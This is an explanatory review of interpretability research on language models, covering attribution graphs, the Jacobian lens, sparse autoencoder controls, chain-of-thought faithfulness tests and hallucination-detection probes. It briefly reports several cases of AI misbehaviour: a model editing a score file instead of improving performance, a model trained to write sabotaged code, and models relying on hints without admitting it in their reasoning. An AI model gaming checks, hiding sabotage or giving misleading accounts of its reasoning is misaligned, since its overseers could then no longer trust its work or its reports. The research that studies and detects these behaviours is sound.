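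In the most telling test, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features for California. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

The swap shows that these features can control the answer, which is hard to explain if the model only has a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. It does not measure how much of the original answer came through Texas and how much through that link. Some of the other results are weaker evidence than they appear because the procedure holds earlier layers at set values, which guarantees part of their agreement with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output.

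### How much a graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. The published examples come from those successes, and even in these the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Since the method copies the attention weights, it cannot explain why the model attended to one token rather than another. Anthropic said in 2025 that a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words.

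Other groups have since built their own versions. These reproduced many of the original findings, mostly on small models, according to a joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations (opening section by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath). Sometimes, though, the error nodes were so prominent that nobody could trace the important steps.

The review also notes that each graph covers a single prompt. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. Other research suggests that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs of the same task show something closer to a lookup table, with separate features for different combinations of inputs. Both descriptions can predict many of the same answers, so correct predictions on those sums don't show which description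 is right.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 Anthropic published a cheaper method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The method, called the Jacobian lens or J-lens, turns a hidden state into a ranked list of words. It relies on an average:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer

The fraction is how much a tiny change to a hidden state at one layer would change the hidden states at the last layer, for the same token and later ones. The researchers averaged this over 1,000 prompts to get one table of numbers per layer. Multiplying a hidden state by its layer's table and then applying the model's usual final step gives a score for every word or word piece in the vocabulary. A high score means that, across many contexts, the hidden state would make the model more likely to write that word at some point. J-space is the researchers' name for the space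 that combinations of a few of these word directions can describe.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list at the middle layers includes "spider", a word found in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step like this one, a swap produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

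To check whether the "spider" direction simply contained some of the direction for "8", the researchers compared swapping the middle step with swapping the answer itself. Swapping the middle step took effect in earlier layers, which suggests that the model uses that step before computing the answer.

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes an attempt by Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, to repeat the work on another company's model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He and two junior researchers reproduced several of the findings, but not those on poetry and arithmetic. On prompts with a middle step, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the step, so the sceptic's explanation could still be right for Qwen. Nanda suspects that his questions were too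 easy because they used closely related pairs such as France and Paris. He is still persuaded by Anthropic's main claim that models store middle steps in a shared set of directions.

### Information that is present but unused

One experiment in the J-lens paper shows especially clearly the difference between a model containing information and using it. The researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and four kinds of task: naming the language, answering a question that depended on it, continuing the passage, and saying whether the language changed partway through. The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens lists about equally often for all four.

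They then replaced "Spanish" with "French". When asked to name the language, Claude answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when someone had inserted a French sentence. The results were much the same across eight passages.

Claude must have used some information about the language to continue in Spanish, but that information did not come from the direction the researchers changed. The lists showed "Spanish" in every case, so someone who read only the lists could not have told where it mattered.

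The same caution applies to probes and SAEs, which only read hidden states and so don't by themselves show that the model uses what they find. Activation patching and feature swaps can show that the model uses what they change. An attribution graph falls in between, because its links are effects inside the replacement model and still need to be tested in the original.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity predicted emotional scenes. The researchers had tested so many spots that some matched by chance, and the analysis did not correct for this.

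*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that research on neural networks has the same problem in a more serious form. Many of its methods return convincing explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. In one experiment, the researchers trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using the hidden states of BERT, an older language model. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer. The researchers then repeated the procedure on 100 copies of BERT with random weights and calculated:

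p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / 101

A small p means that random networks seldom match the trained one. By this test, no layer of the trained model was clearly better than the random copies. A probe for parts of speech passed only in the middle layers. The random networks probably do well because the words themselves already reveal much of the grammar, and random layers preserve that information.

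A third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small model's representations of their names. The model, Pythia-160m, starts with a vector for each token, and these initial vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. With random layers on top, the figure fell to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained model did clearly better. This control supports the claim that training taught the model something about geography, although much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

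Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do badly on similar checks. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs trained on Pythia models of many sizes with SAEs trained on randomized versions of the same models. In many settings, the two groups scored about equally well for interpretability.

Korznikov and colleagues built artificial hidden states, each with 100 numbers, from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. They then trained four types of SAE on these states to see how many of the directions each would recover. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore rebuild hidden states fairly well while missing most of the directions that make them up.

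They also trained SAEs on real models while keeping some of the SAE's own parts random or nearly random. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal SAEs. On a test of editing the model's output, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for normal SAEs. One of the three partly random versions slightly weakens the comparison, because each direction could turn by up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point, which leaves room for real learning. Even so, a high score on these tests is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts.

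### Google DeepMind's negative results

Smith and colleagues tested whether SAEs help with a practical task, detecting harmful intent. They expected a classifier built from a few SAE features to handle unfamiliar prompts better than an ordinary probe, because it would have less chance to learn accidental patterns. A classifier using one feature could not fit the training examples. One using about 20 features fitted them well but did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

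Ordinary probes also performed worse when the researchers gave them the SAE's reconstructed hidden states instead of the originals, which suggests the SAE had lost relevant information. The team gave basic SAE research a lower priority.

They did not abandon SAEs altogether, because the features had helped them find a flaw in their data. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections, and small formatting differences, such as a bracket at the end, made the harmful ones identifiable. The team removed these differences before the comparison, which helped the ordinary probes too. They think they could have found the flaw with simpler methods, given more time.

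### The charge of reification

In *Reify This*, Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026) raise a more basic objection, accusing interpretability researchers of reification, or treating an abstraction as if it were a thing.

Weatherby and colleagues mainly draw a comparison with IQ. Early psychologists such as Charles Spearman gave people many mental tests and used factor analysis, a method that condenses a large set of measurements into a few underlying variables. They took the main variable to be intelligence, a real thing behind all the scores. Weatherby and colleagues argue, following the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, that factor analysis will produce such a variable from any data, even a mixture of oak trees, boat speeds, cat whiskers and film reviews, so finding one is no evidence that it corresponds to anything. They add that researchers at different laboratories still disagree about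 what internal representations are and how to find them.

This argument is easy to make against SAEs. They turn numbers into components that people then name, and Heap and colleagues showed that SAEs do this even for random networks. Researchers in the field also concede part of the point. Lindsey and colleagues write that their notion of a feature "remains fuzzy", and Smith and colleagues doubt that a set of "true concepts" exists for an SAE to find.

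The comparison with IQ works less well for interventions. Spearman could not replace one person's general intelligence with another's and predict which test answers would change. The Dallas experiment came close to doing that. The researchers labelled and grouped the features before measuring any effects. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a different prompt, the model gave the one capital their hypothesis predicted. The "Texas" label is therefore more than a name for a correlation, though the result doesn't prove that "Texas" is a distinct object inside the model.

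Interventions also have weaknesses. Lindsey and colleagues had to intervene more strongly in some swaps than in others, especially when the new features did not represent a US state, and each adjustment gives a researcher another chance to get the expected result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which some causal methods also produced explanations for random networks. It recommends running controls and testing each part separately. In the system with two copies, switching off A alone leaves the output on, which rules out the claim that the output depends entirely on A.

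The charge of reification is strongest against some of the language that laboratories use. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) says that when a J-space pattern is active, Claude has the word "on its mind". The spider experiment shows that changing a direction changes an answer, but this result does not require a mind.

### Whether the tools are useful

A tool can be useful even if nobody agrees on what a feature is. Smith and colleagues suggest using ordinary probes to monitor models for unsafe behaviour with little compute. For that purpose, a probe needs to be accurate on new cases, but the model doesn't have to use the information the probe detects. Researchers still need controls to show that a probe is useful, since one that appears to work may only be detecting brackets in the text.

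Tools that produce hypotheses can be held to a lower standard. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its demands, and Nanda expects the J-lens to be useful mainly for exploration. He predicts many false positives and says he wouldn't be surprised if the lens failed to help in a given investigation.

Anthropic used the J-lens on a case from its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The model was asked to improve a system's performance score but edited the file of scores instead. The word "manipulation" appeared in the J-lens list while the model was writing the false figures. The edit was visible in the transcript, so the list added at most a clue about why the model made it.

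The tools would be more useful for finding faults that don't show in the output. Anthropic applied the J-lens to a model that colleagues had deliberately trained in a way that led it to write sabotaged code. On ordinary coding requests, where the model's answers looked normal, the lists contained "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud", while those for an unmodified model contained nothing similar. But the researchers knew what they were looking for. Nanda also warns that this kind of training can distort a model's internals, for instance by keeping the training's subject active all the time. A fault that arises by accident may be harder to see.

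## Explanations the model writes about itself

Reading a model's hidden states requires access to its weights, which most users don't have. But anyone can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer, and many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. The chatbot's reply and the written reasoning are both self-explanations, accounts that a model writes of its own answers. A citation is also a self-explanation if the model presents it as the source of what it wrote.

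When a model explains its own answer, no step in generating the text checks the explanation against the computation that produced the answer, so the explanation can be fluent and detailed but false.

### Explaining an answer already given

An explanation that a model writes after its answer can't have helped to produce that answer. The explanation could still be accurate, because self-attention lets the model draw on the hidden states of earlier tokens while it writes. But the model can usually write a plausible explanation without that information, just as a person who sees only a question and its answer can usually think of a reason for the answer.

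Lindsey and colleagues compared one such explanation with the computation behind it. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

The attribution graph of the same sum showed two parallel paths instead. In one, features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92, a rough estimate of the answer. In the other, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 led to a feature for a sum ending in 5, which gave the last digit. The two paths combined to give 95.

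The researchers also have some causal evidence for the last-digit path. The same 6 + 9 feature was active when the model predicted the year in a journal citation, which it could calculate by adding the volume number to the year before the journal began. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 + 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating the many descriptions of carrying the 1 in its training text, so its explanation accurately describes how people add. The model developed its own method of adding during training, and no text described that method.

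### Reasoning before answering

Step-by-step reasoning, or chain of thought, is different because the model uses its own steps as input when it writes the answer. The steps can therefore affect the answer, and researchers can test whether they do. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes experiments in which Tamera Lanham's team cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. The effect on the answers varied a lot from task to task.

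Reasoning written before the answer can still be unfaithful on a hard problem, even if the same model can be faithful on an easy one. In the maths example, the user suggested an answer to a hard cosine problem, and Claude worked backwards from it. When the problem needed only the square root of 0.64, Anthropic found features for the intermediate step, the square root of 64, so the written reasoning matched at least that part of the computation.

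Some of a model's reasoning may not appear in the text it writes. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports tests in which researchers gave models filler tokens, which contain nothing useful about the problem. On one task, these tokens raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45.8% to 57.0%. They probably help because each extra token gives the model another set of hidden states to compute with, and a person reading the filler would learn nothing about that computation.

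### The hint test

The main test of self-explanations has three steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, with a hint that points to a different option.
3. If the model switches to that option, check whether its explanation mentions the hint.

The result is a disclosure rate:

disclosure rate = switches where the explanation acknowledges the hint / all switches to the hinted option

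Researchers don't need to look inside the model, because they planted the likely cause of the switch themselves.

According to Young, Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They arranged the answers in the prompt's worked examples in a pattern that hinted at an answer, or attributed an answer to an authority figure. These changes influenced the models' answers on a set of hard reasoning tasks, but the models' written reasoning did not mention the changes.

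Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* applied the test, using six kinds of hint, to reasoning models, which are trained to write long reasoning before they answer. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length is not a sign of openness. When further training led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

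Young repeated the test in 2026 on 12 models with published weights, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, not counting one hint that only reordered the options. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the reasoning in 7,161 of these cases, or 69.7%, as acknowledging reliance on the hint. Rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the difference.

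The kind of hint also mattered:

| Hint | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gives this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% |

Models disclosed hints about graders and stolen answer keys most often, but few users will ever include these in a prompt. They most often left out hints that told them what an expert thinks or reminded them of what they wrote before, which many users do include.

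People who read only the final answer learn even less. A rough keyword search found some acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93% and 0%. Young describes this as suppression, but the prompt asked the models to choose one option, and a short answer may omit the hint because it omits the rest of the reasoning too.

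### Results for newer models

Anthropic said in its 2025 model reports that the hint test had stopped working because newer Claude models rarely used the hints. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post about a project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes this. The project ran the test on 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and all of them followed some hints. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely mentioned them. However, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show only summaries of their newest models' reasoning, so the full reasoning may have mentioned hints that the summaries left out.

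All 30 models disclosed wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of that gap came from a flaw in the test. A model that gets a question wrong may get it right on a second try without help, and the test then counts the switch as an undisclosed use of the hint. When the researchers removed questions that a model sometimes answered correctly without a hint, the gap fell to 19 points.

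Chatbots also take in information that nobody typed into the conversation, for example by opening a user's emails. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models disclose the influence of such material. One question concerned a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Either the user's message or the result of a software tool revealed whether the user was liberal or conservative. Some versions summarised the user's views, while others supplied raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer those views.

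They tested 15 models with published weights and counted only questions on which the model had taken no firm side without the added information. Answers matched the user's views in 43% to 58% of cases, depending on the version. They then measured how often the reasoning for these matching answers included an explicit decision to tailor the response. For every model, this was less common when the views came from a tool than from the user's message, and less common with raw material than with a summary. The gap between tool and message was 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

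Gema and colleagues also told the models to name the source of each relevant piece of information and say how it had shaped the answer. Models sometimes followed the user's views without saying so, and how often they did this differed between views that came from a tool and views in the user's message. The instruction narrowed this difference for seven models but widened it for four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mostly because the models became less open about views in the user's message rather than more open about those from tools.

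### What a missing hint proves

A disclosure rate depends heavily on who or what reads the reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) classified the same texts with two methods and got rates of 68.3% and 98.9% for Qwen3.5-27B. Young argues that faithfulness measured this way is not an objective property of a model. Rates also vary between studies. DeepSeek-R1's was 39% in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in Young's, although Young's hints were also more explicit.

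A case from the Redwood project shows why model judges disagree about whether a model has acknowledged relying on a hint. DeepSeek-R1 worked through a contract law question at length, reached option B, and added that the answer in the attached data "confirms" it. Claude 3 Opus judged that this acknowledged relying on the hint, but Claude Opus 4.8 judged that it did not, because the legal analysis led to B without the hint. Both readings are reasonable, and nobody has a correct label to decide between them.

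*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) makes the broader objection that an explanation that fails to mention a hint may be incomplete rather than false. A model performs many computations in parallel, and any account in ordinary sentences has to compress them and leave things out. In some of the models tested, more than half of the reasoning texts that the hint test had flagged as unfaithful counted as faithful by other measures. Giving models more computation for answering raised the rate at which they disclosed hints to as much as 90% in some settings. The paper also reports that a hint can change the answer through the written reasoning even when the reasoning never mentions it.

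*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests how a hint could influence a model's answer without appearing in its written reasoning. The hint may push each step slightly towards one option, and those steps then help produce the answer. Mentioning the hint would not help the model solve the problem, so there is little reason to include it in the text.

Even if this objection is right about the steps the model wrote, the explanation still leaves out the hint, which some readers need to know about. If a model recommends a drug mainly because of a remark in the prompt, and a doctor asks why, an answer that gives only three sound medical reasons is misleading, even if all three played a part. The hint test is good evidence that an explanation omits something important, but weak evidence that the rest of it is invented.

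### Predicting answers to new questions

Another way to judge an explanation is by whether it helps someone predict the model's answers to other questions, a property called simulatability. If a model predicts heart disease and explains that the patient's age decided it, a reader can expect a different answer for a much younger patient, and can test this by asking the model about one.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured this for 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven collections of data, on subjects such as heart disease, employees who leave their jobs and moral dilemmas. In most of these collections, the two cases in a pair were real records that differed in one or two details. Five other models saw the first case and the tested model's answer, and predicted its answer to the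 second case. They did this once without the explanation and once with it. The score is:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, for example, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%, because the explanation removed a third of the errors. A gain of 0 means the explanation made no difference, and a negative gain means it made predictions worse.

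Self-explanations helped predictors work out the second answer for all 18 models, with normalised gains from 11% to 36.5%. The average gain was 42.8% on diabetes cases but only 6% on moral dilemmas. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the second answer wrong after reading them.

Any sensible explanation could have produced these gains, so Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanations with ones from models in other families that had given the same answer. A model's own explanations did better in every family, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the normalised gain was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with those of other models. The difference suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about itself that other models' explanations lack. But explanations from a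 model with no access to the original computation still provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit.

The predictors in this study were language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar test with both human users and models, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive.

### Written reasons compared with input attribution

Researchers can use simulatability to compare self-explanations directly with input attribution. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave three older models with seven or eight billion parameters a passage and a question about it. GPT-5-mini then tried to predict each model's answer to another question about the same passage. Hong and Roth put attribution scores into words using fixed sentences such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by the highest-scoring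 part of the passage.

| Explanation given to the predictor | Increase in exactly correct predictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The sentence with the highest attribution score | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Reasons written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The word with the highest attribution score | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Written reasoning did best, but reasons given after the answer did worse than a single sentence copied from the passage. When another model rewrote the attribution results in smoother language, their score rose by only about 2 points.

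Much of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning came from the information it contained about the passage. In one case, the predictor had to guess how a model would answer a question about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without the reasoning, it guessed a date. The reasoning included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, which any careful reader could have noticed, and the predictor then correctly expected the model to give no answer.

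Hong and Roth tested this by using one model's reasoning to predict other models' answers. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. About three-quarters of the gain was therefore not specific to Llama.

### Right predictions from a wrong cause

An explanation can help people predict a model's answers accurately and still misdescribe how the model reached them. For example, someone who believes Claude's explanation that it adds by carrying the 1 will predict that it answers 85 to 47 + 38. That prediction will be right if Claude adds correctly, whatever method it uses.

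The same thing can happen when two causes usually occur together. In Rudin's example, an explanation names race when the model uses age and criminal record. The mistake would show up only in cases where the stated cause and the real one lead to different answers, and a test may contain few of them.

Mayne and colleagues found a case in which the right comparison exposed a false reason. GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and explained that, because the numbers were equal, it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Under its stated principle, it would have let the car continue both times. GPT-5.2 answered each version only once, so chance could have affected the result,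 but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

A reader could not have spotted the problem from the first explanation alone, because its principle is respectable. A model could hide social bias in the same way, by giving a neutral reason for rejecting a job applicant, but Mayne and colleagues did not find that models generally do this. When models predicted income, their explanations were no more likely to mislead if the two people differed in race, sex or age, but were more likely to mislead if they differed in education or occupation.

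### Testing the explanation or improving it

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) treats every explanation as a prediction and tests it by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B described a short piece of code that picks a random number from 2 to 11, but it gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. A second AI system proposed that the names "max" and "min" in the code caused the error. When it renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts.

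The same method can find the cause of a hallucination. One model invented a file name instead of reporting that the file was missing. Its instructions said to reply with "NO other text", and when the researchers' system removed that rule, the model mentioned the missing file. These results identify what in the prompt caused the error but not how the model computed it, and Karvonen and colleagues claim no more than that.

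They also tested whether tools that read hidden states, including sparse autoencoders, could help Claude Opus 4.8 predict the results of such edits. None of the three tools improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited detail and the resulting behaviour, but almost never that one caused the other.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examined explanations in which a model rewrites a text so that its own answer would change, for instance by replacing the negative words in a film review. Telling models to pick out the evidence first made the rewrites look more like human explanations but lowered their faithfulness.

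Training models to report on themselves is more promising. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers trained two models to make choices according to random weights for five attributes, without showing them the weights. The models' reports of how much each attribute mattered correlated with the true weights at about 0.5, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one. Further training on accurate reports raised the correlation to about 0.75 on new subjects. The models may have learned facts about their preferences rather than observed themselves making decisions, but their reports became more accurate either way.

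Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change their own answers, and the skill carried over to kinds of prompts not used in training. Training models to write open-ended explanations had weaker and more mixed results. For a single important answer, running the edited prompt is still more reliable than asking the model to predict the result. A full automated investigation, which runs 5 to 15 such experiments, costs about one or two dollars.

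## Hallucination: what internal signals detect and what they miss

Karvonen and colleagues could look for the cause of an invented file name because they already knew the name was false. Readers usually don't know which statements in an answer to doubt, so researchers have looked for signs inside a model that it is making something up. How well these signs work depends partly on why the model got the fact wrong.

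### Why models make things up

One cause is a gap in knowledge. Kalai and colleagues proved that gaps can lead to errors even if every sentence in the training text is true. They compare writing true statements with a job that should be easier, sorting statements into true and false. Any language model can do this sorting if it counts a statement as true whenever its probability is above a certain threshold. A model that sorts badly must also write badly:

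error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the model's chance of writing a false statement. The sorting error is the share of statements it puts in the wrong group when half are true and half are false. |V| is the number of possible true statements, |E| is the number of possible false ones, and δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a huge body of text.

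No pattern links names to birthdays, so a model can't infer the birthday of someone its training text never mentions. It can sort right dates from wrong ones no better than by flipping a coin, so its sorting error is about 0.5. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the ratio of right to wrong dates, |V|/|E|, is tiny. The error rate is therefore close to 1 if the model names a date. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn.

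The training text also sets a minimum error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in it appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage. Statisticians use the share of items seen only once to estimate how much a sample has missed.

A model can avoid these errors by saying that it doesn't know, and later training is partly meant to teach this. But most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so guessing can only raise a model's score. Kalai and colleagues report that on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. A ranking by right answers alone puts o4-mini ahead, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

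Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to penalise confident errors. If a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost three, guessing would raise a model's expected score only if it had more than a 75% chance of being right.

A model can also get a fact wrong because of an association it has learned. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. This association helps a model complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" correctly, but it can also lead the model to write that he was born in Chicago instead of Honolulu.

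### A default refusal that familiar names switch off

Kalai and colleagues explain in general terms why models guess. Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to study what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku on particular questions. The model completed the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", but when they posed this as a user's question, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

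In the graph for the question, a group of features labelled "can't answer" pushes the model towards the apology. The chat format activates these features, so declining appears to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen the "can't answer" group. For a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppress it, and the model replies "Basketball".

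To test this, the researchers activated the "known answer" features during the Batkin question, and the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the same features during the Jordan question, the model sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he didn't write. Several of the "known answer" features were weakly active. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and a co-author of the study.

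This may explain why Claude answered at all, but not exactly why it chose that paper. A well-known paper on deep learning is, however, a reasonable guess for a well-known deep learning researcher. The account of the mechanism is also incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the Jordan question, and many interventions worked only at strengths far above the features' normal activity.

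Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in two Gemma 2 models and in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked each model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders to find features that separate the two groups:

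separation = share of unknown names that activate the feature − share of known names that activate it

The selected feature is the one that did best across all four kinds of name. In the smaller Gemma model, it is active on the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and on "20 Angry Men", an altered version of the film title *12 Angry Men*. Reversing the subtraction finds features for known names.

Adding the "unknown" direction to the hidden states of the smaller Gemma's chat version made it refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could also make it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Preventing the model from adding anything to its hidden states in that direction greatly reduced refusals. The researchers had found this direction in Gemma before its chat training, so chat training probably repurposed an existing familiarity signal.

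The "unknown" direction also interferes with recall. In Gemma, some attention components carry facts about a name to the place where the model writes its answer. Adding the direction made these components attend less to the name, even for names the model knew. As in Claude, the interventions were large, about twice the length of the hidden state. Their effects were weaker in the bigger Gemma model and in Llama.

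Since a familiar name doesn't guarantee a right answer, Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a feature that predicts errors among the questions a chat model did answer. The best one responds to text about undisclosed information, such as a news report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. Its AUROC was 0.73, which means it had a 73% chance of scoring a random question the model got wrong above a random one it got right. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1.

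### Probes for invented names

A common way to detect hallucinations without looking inside the model is to ask it the same question several times. Semantic entropy measures how much the answers differ in meaning:

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Each c is a group of answers that mean the same thing, and p(c) is that group's share of all the answers. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai in three attempts, so each has a share of 1/3 and H is log 3, or about 1.1. If the three dates had matched, H would have been 0, even if the date was wrong. The method also takes a lot of computation because the model has to produce many answers.

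Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, wanted to flag false names, dates and citations while the model was still writing. They used probes, which need only the hidden states that the model computes anyway. Training the probes took three steps:

1. Several models wrote answers to factual prompts, most of them long, which gave about 25,000 labelled examples.
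2. Claude Sonnet 4 picked out the names, dates and other specific items in each answer and searched the web for evidence. An item counted as hallucinated if Claude found it unsupported or couldn't find enough information.
3. Every token in an item received that item's label, and the probe learned to predict the labels from hidden states near the model's last layer.

Often only part of an item is wrong, such as the last two digits in "born in 2002". Training therefore rewards the probe for giving a high score to at least one token in a false item, and the item's score is its highest token score.

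The researchers also trained an adapted probe, which makes small adjustments to the model's weights so that errors are easier to detect. These adjustments can change what the model writes. On Llama-3.1-8B, penalising such changes kept the answers close to the original model's, and the probe still reached an AUROC of 0.89.

The AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B were:

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Adapted probe |
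|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Trivia questions | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Maths problems | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes' training included no medical or maths examples, so the last row suggests that they detect more than false names. Their lead was less consistent on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. On trivia, a measure of that model's uncertainty about its next token scored 0.94, against 0.92 for the linear probe. Probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones.

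All these results depend on labels that contain errors. A person who checked 50 items agreed with Claude on 84% of them. In another check, using paraphrased Wikipedia passages with 904 inserted errors, Claude found 80.6% of the errors but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. For the long answers, Claude's labels were used both to train the probes and to grade them, so an AUROC of 0.90 measures agreement with Claude rather than with the truth. If Claude labeled real but obscure people as made up because it found too little about them, a probe that learned to flag the same people would be scored as correct.

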